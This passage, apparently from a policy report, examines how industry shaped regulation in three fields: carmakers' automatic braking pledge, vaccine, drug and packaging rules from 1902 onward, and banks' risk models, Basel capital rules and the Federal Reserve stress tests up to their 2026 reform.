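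The episode fits the survey experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, in which a broad but shallow voluntary measure substantially reduced demand for regulation. The pledge covered almost the entire market, required little of each car, and satisfied the regulator. Campaigners soon became dissatisfied and returned to politics, as Lyon had argued citizens unhappy with voluntary measures can do. A proposal to require automatic braking appeared in congressional bills in 2020 and 2021 before becoming law.

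Early adoption may also be making further delay easier to defend. Morrison began the announcement of the proposed extension by saying that automatic braking was already standard on almost all light vehicles. Delaying a binding rule causes fewer deaths when most new cars have at least a basic system. Still, NHTSA's stated reasons for the extension concerned the performance of current cars, and the industry had also lobbied and sued. It is hard to say how much the pledge added to that pressure.

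The pledge had no visible influence on the content of the rule's tests. It came before the rule, but the rule does not resemble it, so it does not meet the next criterion for lasting influence. Both cover vehicles only up to 10,000 pounds, but NHTSA commonly uses that limit in its standards for light vehicles. The rule omits the pledge's low thresholds, its exemption for one vehicle in twenty and its reliance on a company's word that its system works.

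The insurers' institute had more influence on what carmakers' systems could do. In 2019 it began testing how well cars avoid pedestrians, and it later added tests at night. In 2024 it replaced the vehicle test the pledge relied on with a faster one that also uses a motorcycle and a lorry trailer as targets. Between the 2023 and 2024 model years, the share of cars that avoided a stationary vehicle in every run at 43 mph rose from 10 to 56 percent. NHTSA used these figures to argue that its own rule was practical. The figures are weaker evidence that cars could pass the rule's hardest tests, which are run at higher speeds, and this may explain why NHTSA was later disappointed by the industry's progress.

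The institute showed that carmakers could improve quickly when a rating depended on it. It may not have given NHTSA the idea of testing for pedestrians, since the agency had proposed rating cars on this in 2015. The institute could also raise its standards without writing a formal rule or defending one in court. Insurers pay for many of the injuries and repairs that follow a crash, so they have a financial reason to keep asking for better brakes.

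Ratings cannot force a company to act, however, and a car with a poor rating can stay on sale. In December 2026, the institute's president, David Harkey, praised carmakers for keeping the pledge but also advised buyers to check that the vehicle they wanted had automatic emergency braking.

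## Medicines: three episodes in which manufacturers met a rule early or helped to write it

Carmakers offered their 2016 pledge in place of a rule, but more than a century earlier, the largest American vaccine makers seem to have wanted a binding law and quietly helped to pass one. Drug companies later backed a federal packaging rule while they were already changing their packages, and since 1990 their trade associations have drafted testing guidelines with regulators.

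### The Biologics Control Act of 1902

Biologics are medicines made from living things. Around 1900 the two most important were smallpox vaccine, grown on calves, and diphtheria antitoxin, which came from the blood of horses injected with diphtheria toxin. New York City's health department began distributing antitoxin in January 1895. Two companies, Parke-Davis of Detroit and H. K. Mulford of Philadelphia, started selling it at about the same time.

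Both companies had hired academic bacteriologists, but many of their competitors in smallpox vaccine were much less sophisticated. *Early smallpox vaccine manufacturing in the United States* (Esparza, Lederman and colleagues, 2020) describes the "vaccine farms" of the period as small businesses, most of them started by doctors, with a stable and an operating room. State officials inspected them occasionally, and the farms judged their vaccine mostly by users' testimonials. But the large companies' higher standards were not necessarily early compliance, since they needed bacteriologists to make antitoxin at all.

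In 1901 the St. Louis health department distributed antitoxin from a horse that had developed tetanus. Its staff had backdated the serum and had not tested it on guinea pigs, and thirteen children died. That autumn about eighty people in Camden, New Jersey, caught tetanus after smallpox vaccination, and eleven died. Nearly all the vaccine used there came from Mulford. The local health board found no contaminated vaccine, but many people still suspected the vaccine.

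Congress passed the Biologics Control Act within a year. It banned the sale of vaccines, antitoxins and similar products across state lines unless they came from a federally licensed plant. *Biologics Centennial* (Junod, 2002) gives the usual account, that the medical society of the District of Columbia proposed the law. The lawyer Terry Coleman argues instead, in *Early Developments in the Regulation of Biologics* (2016), that the large manufacturers initiated it, with secret help from the federal Public Health Service.

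The companies were willing to accept regulation if it helped them avoid public competition. They feared that state and city governments would respond to the deaths by making vaccines themselves. Massachusetts already produced antitoxin and was considering making vaccine too. Mulford had gone to court several times to stop public production, and Parke-Davis had recruited Senator James McMillan of Michigan to oppose the Agriculture Department's free animal vaccines.

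Coleman's evidence that they were behind the bill is circumstantial, because the archives no longer hold the Public Health Service's papers on it. The bill went to a committee that McMillan chaired. It passed without hearings, floor debate or recorded votes, in a Congress that disliked regulating business. The bill's sponsor was one of four senators who controlled the Senate and held up a general food and drug law until 1906. The medical society's statement of support mentioned the deaths in St. Louis, where a public body had made the antitoxin, but not those in Camden.

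A bill presented as District of Columbia business might also have passed quickly because few members noticed it. But in 1917 a Public Health Service official told a meeting of drug manufacturers that the law had substituted regulation for government manufacture. This supports Coleman's account of the motive, though the official was speaking fifteen years later to an audience that would have liked the idea. There is considerably better evidence that the companies wanted the law than that they wrote it.

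Some of the text certainly came from elsewhere. The act's list of regulated products followed French and Italian laws, which the Public Health Service had published in translation in January 1902.

Parke-Davis also tried to influence the regulations. A few weeks after the act passed, the company told the Public Health Service that the rules "cannot be too stringent for us". It suggested requiring expert scientists and a veterinarian, modern sanitary buildings, and rigid tests of purity and safety before a product was released. The first regulations, in 1903, included none of these requirements, only procedures for licensing and inspection. In 1906 officials began to require tests of every batch of smallpox vaccine for microbes, including a special check for tetanus. These tests resemble what the company had suggested, but officials had little need of its suggestion after Camden.

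Manufacturers had a clearer influence on rules about potency. The act contained almost nothing about how potent a product had to be. Antitoxin makers and the pharmacists' association asked the Public Health Service for a standard antitoxin that companies could measure their own against, and the Service began issuing one in April 1905. Potency standards later became a major part of federal regulation.

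### Who lost from the act, and what the licence was worth

In the first round of inspections, officials examined ten plants and recommended refusing licences to four. Two of the four then corrected their faults. Several other producers closed rather than submit to inspection. Coleman suspects that the large companies also hoped to raise their rivals' costs, but thinks this motive can't be separated from a wish to restore public confidence.

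Some small producers survived. Esparza and colleagues list 14 of the best-known vaccine farms of 1897 and eight establishments licensed to make smallpox vaccine in 1912. At least two of the eight had grown out of farms on the earlier list, and one of those was essentially a one-man business. Mulford received licence number 2 despite the suspicions about its vaccine in Camden.

Public production did not disappear either. New York City stopped selling antitoxin to outsiders in 1903, but its health department was still a licensed vaccine maker in 1912, and Massachusetts expanded its own production. The law may, however, have slowed the spread of public manufacture.

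A federal licence was also useful in public disputes. In January 1904 newspapers accused antitoxin makers of forming a trust to raise prices. Parke-Davis replied in a letter, printed in *The Alleged Serum Trust* (1904), that it worked under federal licence and supervision and that its prices had fallen. The price of its concentrated serum had fallen, but the company had stopped selling a weaker grade, so its cheapest package of 1,000 units had risen from $1.50 to $2.00. That package now included a device for injecting the serum.

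Congress moved the licensing system into a broader public health law in 1944, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which took it over in 1972, still licenses biologics. The system also made products safer early on. According to Coleman, vaccine contamination fell sharply, and the severely sore arms that had often followed vaccination became uncommon.

### The duty to prove that a medicine works

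The 1902 act was much weaker on whether products worked. At first the Public Health Service believed it could not refuse a licence to a clean but useless product. It interpreted the act narrowly so that fewer worthless products would carry a government licence number. Coleman thinks the act gave the companies what they wanted at the time, which was for federal inspectors to approve the well-run plants.

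Two disasters did much to shape the separate laws that covered ordinary medicines. In 1937 more than 100 people, many of them children, died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained the poison diethylene glycol. *A review of the differences and similarities between generic drugs* describes the federal drug law of 1938 as largely a response to this disaster. The law required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but did not require them to prove that it worked.

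In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which added a requirement that manufacturers provide "substantial evidence" of a drug's effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was in trouble until the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up its approval in the United States.

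The thalidomide disaster made it possible to pass a drug law, though the drug's danger was unrelated to whether it worked as a sedative. Kefauver's hearings had already put effectiveness on the agenda. Congress dropped his patent proposals, which the industry had fought hard.

The efficacy requirement was not based on what drug companies normally did. Some companies already used controlled trials, but university researchers had done much to develop the method. The FDA later had outside experts review the drugs it had approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. If companies had been voluntarily meeting anything like the new standard, far fewer of their products would probably have failed.

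### Tamper-resistant packaging after the Tylenol murders

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules, a painkiller made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. Someone had put cyanide in the capsules and returned the bottles to shop shelves.

*An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation* (Hamm, 1983) traces packages that show whether they have been opened to the early 1900s, when they mainly deterred pilfering and stopped customers from sampling products. The FDA estimated that 10 to 30 percent of the packages its rule would cover were already tamper-resistant. But no federal standard made their use uniform across the states (HeinOnline, *Poison on the Shelves*, 2020).

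The House of Representatives held a hearing two weeks after the first deaths. Cook County, which includes Chicago, had already approved an ordinance in early October that required sealed containers for all non-prescription medicines sold there. Chicago proposed a similar one.

National manufacturers had good reason to prefer a single federal rule. A company that shipped the same bottle to every state would otherwise have had to follow each local ordinance, and a seal that was legal in one city might not have been in another. The FDA's rule overrode these local requirements. Manufacturers also needed the rule quickly, because customers were frightened and companies had to know which seals would be legal before they ordered machinery.

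The FDA issued its rule on 5 November 1982, about five weeks after the deaths. Federal rules usually take far longer, but the agency made this one final without publishing a draft and invited comments only afterwards. The Christian Science Monitor's *US revises package rules for over-the-counter drugs* reported that the pharmaceutical industry backed the rule.

Companies were already changing their packages. The trade magazine Drug Topics later recalled, in *Amid tampering crisis magazine urges caution*, that it had reported a "big push toward package security" less than a month after the deaths. Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022) dates the start of Tylenol's comeback to 11 November, six days after the rule. Johnson & Johnson must have begun work on its new package before the rule appeared, but it unveiled the finished package too late for the FDA to have based the rule on it.

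The rule also required less than Johnson & Johnson provided. The new Tylenol package had a glued box, a plastic seal around the cap and a foil seal underneath. The FDA required only one barrier or indicator that would give buyers visible evidence of tampering, plus a label telling them what to look for. Even so, Shidler and Fink, in *Changes in the law result from OTC drug product tampering*, describe the three-part package as today's standard for such medicines.

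The Proprietary Association, the trade association of non-prescription drug makers, had some influence on the rule's wording. The FDA said in the Federal Register (1983) that the association had supplied the definitions of packaging technologies, which were basically those in a published industry glossary. But these definitions appeared only in the rule's introduction, in a list of examples. The FDA stressed that companies could use any system that met the performance requirement, and that using a listed one did not guarantee compliance. It rejected cellulose bands as then made, because many people knew how to remove and replace them without leaving a trace.

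This flexibility let companies use equipment and materials they already had or could buy quickly. One critic wanted customers to be able to see signs of tampering on any package before buying it, without opening the box. The FDA refused, arguing that this would rule out many existing technologies, raise costs and delay compliance.

The timetable also helped manufacturers. They had until February 1983 to protect the products most at risk, including capsules and liquids, and until May to protect tablets. Shops could sell old stock until February 1984. One commenter thought this last deadline was meant to limit the industry's losses. The FDA said an earlier date might cause shortages and higher prices, and it expected shops to replace most of the old stock sooner because customers wanted the new packages. The FDA's explanation is reasonable, but the deadline did save companies money.

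The rule probably changed reluctant companies' behaviour more than Johnson & Johnson's. The FDA expected that many manufacturers would have adopted some protection without the rule. It put the annual cost at $20 million to $40 million, or one to two cents a package, whereas the Proprietary Association predicted that consumers would pay two to ten cents more. In a mail survey of drug companies, Hamm found that their costs per package had risen less than their prices, though prices could have risen for other reasons too.

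Later revisions kept the basic requirement but made it stricter. *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (FDA, 1994) proposed that companies seal all two-piece gelatin capsules, the kind the Tylenol poisoner had used. Packaging World reported that the FDA believed 38 of the 50 products on the market already had such seals. The trade association whose members sold more than 90 percent of non-prescription medicines supported the proposal, while smaller companies opposed it. The FDA's final rule (1998) made sealing compulsory. By then most of the affected products already complied, as with electronic stability control in cars.

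### Companies and regulators writing guidelines together

In the packaging case, officials wrote the rule and the trade association supplied information. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) gives industry a formal role in the drafting. Drug regulators and trade associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded it as a conference in 1990 because the three regions' different testing requirements often forced companies to repeat studies.

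Once the council has chosen a topic, a guideline goes through five steps:

1. A working group of experts from regulators and industry drafts a technical document and tries to reach consensus.
2. The council's members, including the industry associations, confirm that consensus. The regulators then adopt the document as a draft guideline.
3. Each regulator consults the public in its own country or region, and the experts revise the draft.
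4. The regulators adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect under its own law.

Industry has no vote at the fourth step. Its influence comes mainly at the start, when its experts help decide which problems the document covers and what counts as a workable solution. By the time outsiders can comment, regulators and companies have already agreed on a text.

One example is the guideline on good clinical practice, known as E6, which the council completed in 1996. It covers how to run trials on people, including informed consent, ethical review, record-keeping and the sponsoring company's duties. According to its introduction, the drafters considered existing practice in the European Union, Japan and the United States, as well as in Australia, Canada, the Nordic countries and the World Health Organization. Much of the content therefore came from standards that public bodies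 had already published, and industry helped to combine them.

E6 has different legal force in different places. The FDA treats it as guidance, while Japan issued a binding ordinance on good clinical practice in 1997. EU law requires sponsors and investigators to take "appropriate account" of the council's guidelines on the subject.

The council first revised E6 substantially in 2016. Companies had been spending heavily on sending staff to hospitals to check trial records line by line. The revision encouraged them to concentrate on the errors most likely to harm patients or distort results. This saved companies money, but the idea did not come only from industry, since the FDA and European regulators had already recommended a similar approach in 2013.

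Academic researchers were less satisfied, and many complained that E6 suited commercial drug trials, put needless burdens on simpler studies, and had been written with too little say from them. For the next revision, the council consulted academic researchers and published draft principles in 2021, two years before the full draft. In the version it adopted in January 2025, the council asks sponsors to build quality into a trial's design and to match their checks to the risks involved. Consent, ethical review and reliable records have remained central to E6 since 1996, but the methods of checking have changed a good deal.

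A reform in October 2015 turned the conference into an association under Swiss law, with an assembly of members. It opened membership to more regulators and to other industry groups, such as makers of generic drugs. The association also got its own secretariat, replacing one provided by an international federation of drug companies. The founding trade associations kept their seats in the assembly and on its management committee, and their experts still help to draft guidelines. Even before 2015, only regulators approved the final texts, so the reform reduced industry's role in running the organisation more than its role in writing guidelines.

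The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed made the most serious criticism of the council's early work. In a 2002 article in *Social Studies of Science*, they argued that regulators and companies had used talk of innovation and scientific progress to justify lower standards for toxicity testing. In the 1990s, for example, the council agreed to shorten the longest general toxicity studies in rats from twelve months to six.

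Defenders of the change replied that the second six months rarely revealed anything important, and that shorter studies used fewer resources and brought useful drugs to patients sooner. Past studies can show how often the extra months mattered, but deciding how many missed hazards would be acceptable in return for faster development required a judgement, and companies that gained from shorter tests helped to make it.

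The council gathered better evidence before a later change to cancer testing. From 2013, companies predicted the results of two-year rat studies before they were known. Regulators made their own assessments and compared both with the outcomes. In 2022 the council adopted guidance that lets a company argue, case by case, that other evidence makes such a study unnecessary.

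## Banks: from their own risk models to the Federal Reserve's stress tests

Drug companies help draft the guidelines for testing medicines. Large banks got a bigger role in the 1990s, when regulators let them use their own computer models to calculate how much capital the rules required. Capital is the money that a bank's owners have at stake, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Banks generally want to hold less of it than regulators would like, so it matters who measures the risk. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators took back much of the responsibility for measuring it.

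### Value-at-risk and stress tests

Banks trade shares, bonds and currencies, and lose money when prices move against them. Value-at-risk (VaR) is an estimate of the most a portfolio is likely to lose over a given period, at a chosen level of confidence.

Suppose a bank holds $100 million of American shares, and their value typically moves by 1 percent a day (the standard deviation). If the daily changes follow a bell curve, the bank will lose more than $2.33 million, or 2.33 standard deviations, on about one day in a hundred. That amount is the one-day VaR at 99 percent confidence. Banks often multiply it by the square root of ten, or 3.16, to get a ten-day figure, which here is $7.4 million.

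A bank can also calculate VaR without assuming that price changes follow a bell curve. In historical simulation, it takes the price changes from each of, say, the last 500 trading days and calculates how each day's changes would affect the portfolio it holds today. The 99 percent VaR is the loss that the portfolio would have exceeded on only five of those days.

Most portfolios face several risks at once, and the total depends on how they move together. *Basel III C* (McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick, 2014) uses J.P. Morgan's example of an American company that owns a foreign government bond. The company loses if interest rates rise or the foreign currency falls. If the VaR is $3 million for interest rates and $4 million for the currency, adding them gives $7 million, which assumes that large losses on both happen together. If the two risks are independent, the combined VaR is the square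 root of 3² + 4², or $5 million. If they tend to offset each other, with a correlation of −0.5, it is about $3.6 million. Changing the assumed correlation can therefore nearly halve the measured risk.

VaR doesn't measure how large the loss could be on the worst day in a hundred, and it relies on prices behaving much as they did in the past. A stress test instead estimates how much a bank would lose in a particular disaster. On 19 October 1987, American share prices fell by about 20 percent. A repeat would cost the bank in the first example about $20 million, nearly nine times its one-day VaR. But a stress test doesn't show how likely the disaster is, and somebody has to choose which disaster to test.

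### How the banks' models got into the rules

McNamara and colleagues trace VaR to the American bank Bankers Trust, where in the late 1970s Charles Sanford and Dan Borge began comparing the return on each transaction with the capital needed to cover its largest likely loss. In 1994 J.P. Morgan released a fuller method, RiskMetrics, with data and software, and many other banks built their models on it.

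The international capital rules of 1988 covered borrowers who fail to repay but set no charge for market losses, so Bankers Trust had no rule to anticipate when it developed its own risk model. By the time J.P. Morgan released RiskMetrics, regulators had proposed a charge for market losses. J.P. Morgan may have hoped to influence the proposal, though a common method was also useful for business.

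In April 1993 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from what were then twelve countries, proposed a standard method for calculating the capital that banks should hold against market losses. The Committee's standards bind banks only once national regulators adopt them. Its *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995) summarises the industry's objections. Banks complained that the standard method gave them no credit for the most accurate measurement techniques and too little for spreading their risks. They also objected that it did not fit their own systems, so they would have to calculate the same risk twice.

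The Committee studied the banks' models in 1994, and in April 1995 it proposed letting banks use them, subject to conditions. Central bank governors endorsed the final version that December, and it became the Market Risk Amendment of 1996. It let banks use either the standard method or, with their supervisor's approval, their own models. American regulators went further and dropped the standard method for general market risk. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996) required banks with large trading businesses to use their own models for that risk from January 1998. The banks that expected to come under the rule had said they would use only their own models anyway.

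The evidence of influence is better here than in most of the earlier cases. The Committee published one proposal before it had studied the banks' models and another afterwards, and it gave the banks' comments and improved practices as reasons for the change. The effect of the models is harder to separate from the effect of the lobbying, because the banks used the models as an argument. But that argument would probably have failed without a working model for the Committee to examine.

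### Fifteen banks, one portfolio

In the second half of 1994, before proposing the change, the Basel Committee tested whether different banks' models would give similar answers. A task force put together a portfolio of about 350 positions, and fifteen banks calculated its VaR for the same date, over ten days and at 99 percent confidence. They also tested four versions of the portfolio, one balanced and one unbalanced, each with and without options. (An option is a contract to buy or sell at a set price, and its value can change out of proportion to the price of the underlying asset.)

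The banks' raw answers differed widely, partly because the instructions for entering the portfolio were ambiguous and partly because some banks handled options with more sophistication than others. After allowing for both, the Committee judged that slightly more than half of the answers were close enough to one another. It gave no figures for the spread.

The remaining differences came largely from choices each bank had made for itself. Some banks estimated volatility from a few months of prices and others from several years. Banks also divided up interest-rate risk differently and disagreed about how to combine different kinds of risk. The choice between historical simulation and a method based on volatilities and correlations made no systematic difference.

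The Committee found the study of banks' models "sufficiently reassuring" to go ahead. That judgment was generous, since nearly half of the answers remained outside the acceptable range even after corrections. But the Committee learned from the study which choices it most needed to restrict, and it based several of its conditions directly on the results.

### The capital formula

Under the amendment, a bank must hold capital each day equal to the larger of two amounts:

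C = max(V, k × A)

V is the previous day's VaR, A is the average VaR over the last 60 trading days, and k is a multiplier of at least 3. Both VaR figures use 99 percent confidence and a ten-day horizon. Supervisors can set a higher multiplier for a bank with weak risk management. If a bank's model leaves out risks specific to one issuer, such as a company running into trouble, the bank must hold extra capital for those risks.

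For the $100 million share portfolio in the example, A is about $7.4 million, so the bank would need about $22 million, just enough to cover a repeat of the October 1987 crash.

The regulators took the general method from the banks but set most of its terms more strictly than the banks wanted:

| Choice | What banks did or asked for | The 1995 proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon | Often one day | Ten trading days |
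| Confidence level | Between 90 and 99 percent | 99 percent |
| Price history | From a few months to several years | At least one year |
| Combining different kinds of risk | More than half of the fifteen banks added them up, and the rest allowed for diversification | Add them up |
| Multiplier | Many asked for a minimum of 1 | At least 3 |

The Committee's 1993 proposal already included the ten-day horizon. A trading desk can change its positions every day in normal markets, but the Committee worried that in a crisis a bank might be unable to sell.

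The Committee gave several reasons for the multiplier. The past may be a poor guide, extreme losses are more common than a bell curve implies, correlations can break down, and buyers can disappear. These reasons justify a margin of safety, but they don't explain why the multiplier should be 3. The American agencies kept it at 3 after receiving 33 comments on their version of the proposal. Commenters strongly supported the use of internal models, but many thought a multiplier of 3 was too high, and most of these said the agencies had not adequately explained why it should be above 1.

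Banks did win a concession on how risks were combined. They had strongly opposed simply adding the risks together because this gave them no credit for diversification. The final amendment allowed supervisors to accept a bank's own estimates of correlation across different kinds of risk.

A bank that managed its trading with a one-day VaR at 95 percent confidence would have measured the risk of the share portfolio at about $1.6 million. With these terms, the rule turned the same model and data into a capital requirement of $22 million, more than thirteen times as much. The gap gives some idea of how much regulators could decide for themselves after adopting the industry's method. It doesn't mean that banks had been reckless, because the two figures have different purposes.

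### Checking the models

A bank that calculates its own capital requirement has a reason to underestimate its risks. Regulators therefore made banks compare their one-day VaR with their actual trading results, a check called backtesting. If a 99 percent VaR is accurate, losses should exceed it on two or three of the 250 trading days in a year.

*The Development of Internal Models Approaches to Bank Regulation & Supervision* (Lopez and Saidenberg, 2001) describes the penalties. A bank with up to four such days in the last 250 is in the green zone, and its multiplier stays at 3. With five to nine, it is in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rises with each additional day. With ten or more, it is in the red zone, where the multiplier is 4 and the bank must improve its system. A multiplier of 4 would raise the requirement in the example from about $22 million to $29 million.

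Lopez and Saidenberg warn that this check passes inaccurate models too often. Suppose losses exceed a bank's VaR on 2 percent of days, twice as often as they should. If each day is independent, the bank still has about a 44 percent chance of staying in the green zone for the year. Regulators could catch more inaccurate models by penalising banks sooner, but they would also penalise more banks with accurate models. Even under the actual rule, such a bank has about an 11 percent chance of landing in the yellow or red zone.

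Banks also had to run stress tests. The Committee wanted them to report their largest recent losses, test their portfolios against past crises such as the 1987 crash, and devise scenarios that would hurt their positions most. In the American consultation, several commenters wanted banks to choose their own methods, and others doubted that regulators needed to require stress tests. The results did not enter the capital formula, though supervisors could compare them with the capital a bank held.

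The amendment also set requirements for management. Each bank needed a risk-control unit independent of its traders and had to use the model's results in its daily decisions, so it couldn't keep a model just for the regulator. Lopez and Saidenberg thought these requirements might matter more than the numerical ones.

Turbulent markets in the second half of 1998 were an early test of the rules. A study of 40 banks in nine countries found that no bank's trading losses over any ten-day period exceeded its capital requirement. More than half had no daily loss larger than their one-day VaR.

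Lopez and Saidenberg counted this as a success for the capital requirement but noted a tension between holding enough capital and measuring risk accurately, since an accurate model should produce some exceptions. They also cited a study of American banks in 1998 and 1999 that found nearly all the exceptions in a single quarter. If models fail together in a crisis, a record of few exceptions over several calm years offers little reassurance.

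### Why regulators lost confidence

The Basel Committee's next set of rules, Basel II, extended the use of internal models from trading to lending. McNamara and colleagues point out that a bank's own models usually gave it a lower capital requirement than the standard method, and that regulators hoped this would encourage banks to improve their models. It also gave banks an incentive to choose models that produced low requirements.

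After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators again tested the models on identical portfolios. In one exercise that the Committee published in 2013, fifteen banks calculated the capital needed for a diversified portfolio, and their answers ranged from €13.4 million to €34.2 million. In a second exercise with seventeen banks, the answers for another diversified portfolio ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million, so one bank could have needed less than a third as much capital as another with the same assets.

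The length of price history was again one of the main causes, almost twenty years after the Committee identified it in the first trial. The Committee's one-year minimum had left banks plenty of room to differ. Some variation is useful, as the Committee recognised in 2013, because banks that all used the same model might all make the same mistake. But wide variation makes it hard to tell whether a bank has a low requirement because it is safe or because it uses a lenient model.

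Regulators responded by restricting the models. In 2009 the Basel Committee added a second VaR charge, calculated from data on a period of market stress. In 2016 it decided to replace VaR in the capital formula with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, and to have supervisors approve models separately for each trading desk. A year later it abolished internal models for operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud and computer failure. It also agreed that if a bank used internal models, its total risk-weighted assets, on which its capital requirement depends, could not be less than 72.5 percent of what the standard methods would give.

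The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, increased its staff of quantitative economists from 31 to 53 and began building models to check the banks' own. McNamara and colleagues quote an anonymous Treasury official who thought this was a waste of time, partly because government modellers had less experience than those at banks. Some banks complained that the extra scrutiny forced them to run two models, one for themselves and one for their supervisors. They had raised a similar objection to the standard method in 1993.

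The banks' influence over method has therefore lasted but weakened. Almost thirty years after the first trading banks used their own models, such banks can still do so if supervisors approve. But the measure has changed, and the floor limits how much capital they can save.

### The test of 2009

Early in 2009 investors did not trust what large American banks said about their losses. The government responded by stress testing the 19 largest together. Supervisors wrote the scenarios, including a deep recession, and suggested a range of loss rates for each type of loan. The banks estimated their own losses, but supervisors challenged the estimates, compared them across banks and adjusted them. In May the supervisors published each bank's results and told ten of the banks to raise a total of $75 billion.

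*Statement on Stress Test Proposal* (2025), by Federal Reserve governor Barr, credits the test with restoring confidence in the banks, helping them raise capital and getting credit flowing again. The government had also promised capital to any tested bank that could not raise enough privately, so the test was not the only cause of these improvements. But the test at least let investors compare the banks on the same assumptions.

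According to Cook's *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), the Federal Reserve made the test annual in 2011. Over the next few years it built its own models. It collects detailed data from each bank and estimates the losses itself, whereas in 1995 supervisors depended on banks to measure market risk.

The Federal Reserve used to keep much of the detail of its models private so that banks could not adjust their portfolios just to pass the test. In 2019 it published considerably more, saying that it wanted to improve public understanding while preserving its ability to test banks independently (Federal Reserve, 2019).

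Stress tests were used in both periods, but in the 1990s banks designed most of their own, and the results had no automatic effect on how much capital they needed. By the 2010s the regulator wrote the scenarios and ran the models, and a bad result could stop a bank from paying dividends.

### From a test result to a capital requirement

Since 2020 the test has directly determined part of each bank's capital requirement. The requirement is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Every large bank must have capital of at least 4.5 percent, plus a "stress capital buffer". The buffer equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio in the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 percent. The very largest banks face a further surcharge.

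Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, and the Federal Reserve's models predict that a severe recession would cut its capital ratio from 12 to 9 percent. That 3-point fall, plus planned dividends worth 0.5 points, gives the bank a buffer of 3.5 percent. Adding the 4.5 percent minimum brings its total requirement to 8 percent, or $40 billion. If a different model predicted a fall of only 2 points, the buffer would be 2.5 percent and the total requirement 7 percent, or $35 billion, which is $5 billion less capital for the same assets.

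A bank that falls below its capital requirement faces limits on dividends and executives' bonuses, as American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* explains. Stress test results also vary a good deal from year to year. Across the tested banks, the projected fall in the capital ratio was 2.8 percentage points in 2024 and 1.8 in 2025. Banks complained that they could not plan for requirements that changed so much and depended on models they could not fully see.

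### The lawsuit and the rules of 2026

Banks argued that the stress tests' scenarios and models were in effect binding rules, because they determined how much capital each bank needed. They said the Federal Reserve should therefore have invited public comment on drafts, as agencies usually do with rules.

On 23 December 2024 the Federal Reserve promised to seek comment on major changes to the stress test. Its announcement, *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework* (2024), cited changes in administrative law. Six months earlier the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, which made it riskier for agencies to defend their practices in court. American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* reports that bank groups still sued soon after the announcement, arguing that the Fed had to put the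 test's scenarios out for public comment.

The announcement came before the lawsuit, but the threat of being sued probably prompted it. *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports a complaint by Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable". The Fed was itself acting early, because it expected that a court might force it to change. New leadership also helps explain how far the reforms went, since Bowman took charge of supervision in 2025 and supported them.

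In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging test results over two years, and in October it proposed opening its models and scenarios to comment. Under the planned timetable, as described by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), the Federal Reserve would publish draft scenarios by 15 October each year, allow at least 30 days for comment and issue final scenarios by 15 February. It would publish full documentation of its models by 15 May, and it would have to answer comments on any material change before using it. A change could count as material if it moved projected capital ratios by 0.2 percentage points, which would be $1 billion of capital for the bank in the example above.

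The Federal Reserve adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Bao (鲍), in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, described them as largely the same as the 2025 proposals. The Federal Reserve must now seek comment every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count. Averaging starts in 2028 so that it covers only results from models that have been through public comment.

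The Federal Reserve expects the reforms to make requirements about 50 percent less volatile without materially changing their overall level. Averaging results over two years could account for all of that reduction. If a bank's projected losses are 4 points for two years and then 2 points for two years, its buffer drops by 2 points at once without averaging, and by 1 point in each of two years with it. If results vary independently from one year to the next, averaging halves the typical yearly change in the buffer. Lower volatility is therefore a weak argument for the other part of the reform, which publishes the models and invites comments on them.

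### The argument over transparency

The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, two of the industry's main lobby groups, welcomed the rules. In a joint statement that Bao quotes, they said that transparency and public participation would make the test more accurate and help banks plan their capital more prudently. Their case is reasonable, because outsiders can find mistakes that the Federal Reserve's staff have missed, and a company can't easily challenge a secret model that costs it billions of dollars. The Basel Committee's 1994 study of banks' models is a good example of a regulator learning from the firms it regulates.

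Barr, who had been in charge of supervision until early 2025, cast the only vote against. Bao reports that Barr expected the reforms to weaken the test significantly and make banks less resilient. A year earlier, when the Federal Reserve proposed the changes, Barr warned in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that banks would study the published models and buy the assets whose risks the models underestimate. They could also make their balance sheets look safer just before the test, or take out temporary hedges that would be unrealistic to maintain in a crisis. He pointed out that the Federal Reserve accepted in its proposal that such gaming would increase, but did not estimate how much capital would be lost as a result. And once the Federal Reserve has published a model, it can't make the details secret again. Using two market shocks may make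 temporary hedges less effective, but it doesn't address gaps in the other models.

Barr also expected comments to push in only one direction. Banks will object where a model sets capital requirements too high, but they have little reason to point out where it sets them too low. The 1995 consultation supports this prediction, since commenters overwhelmingly called the proposed charge excessive. But the agencies kept the multiplier of 3 despite those comments, so one-sided comments need not weaken a rule. The outcome depends on how willing officials are to keep rejecting them each year.

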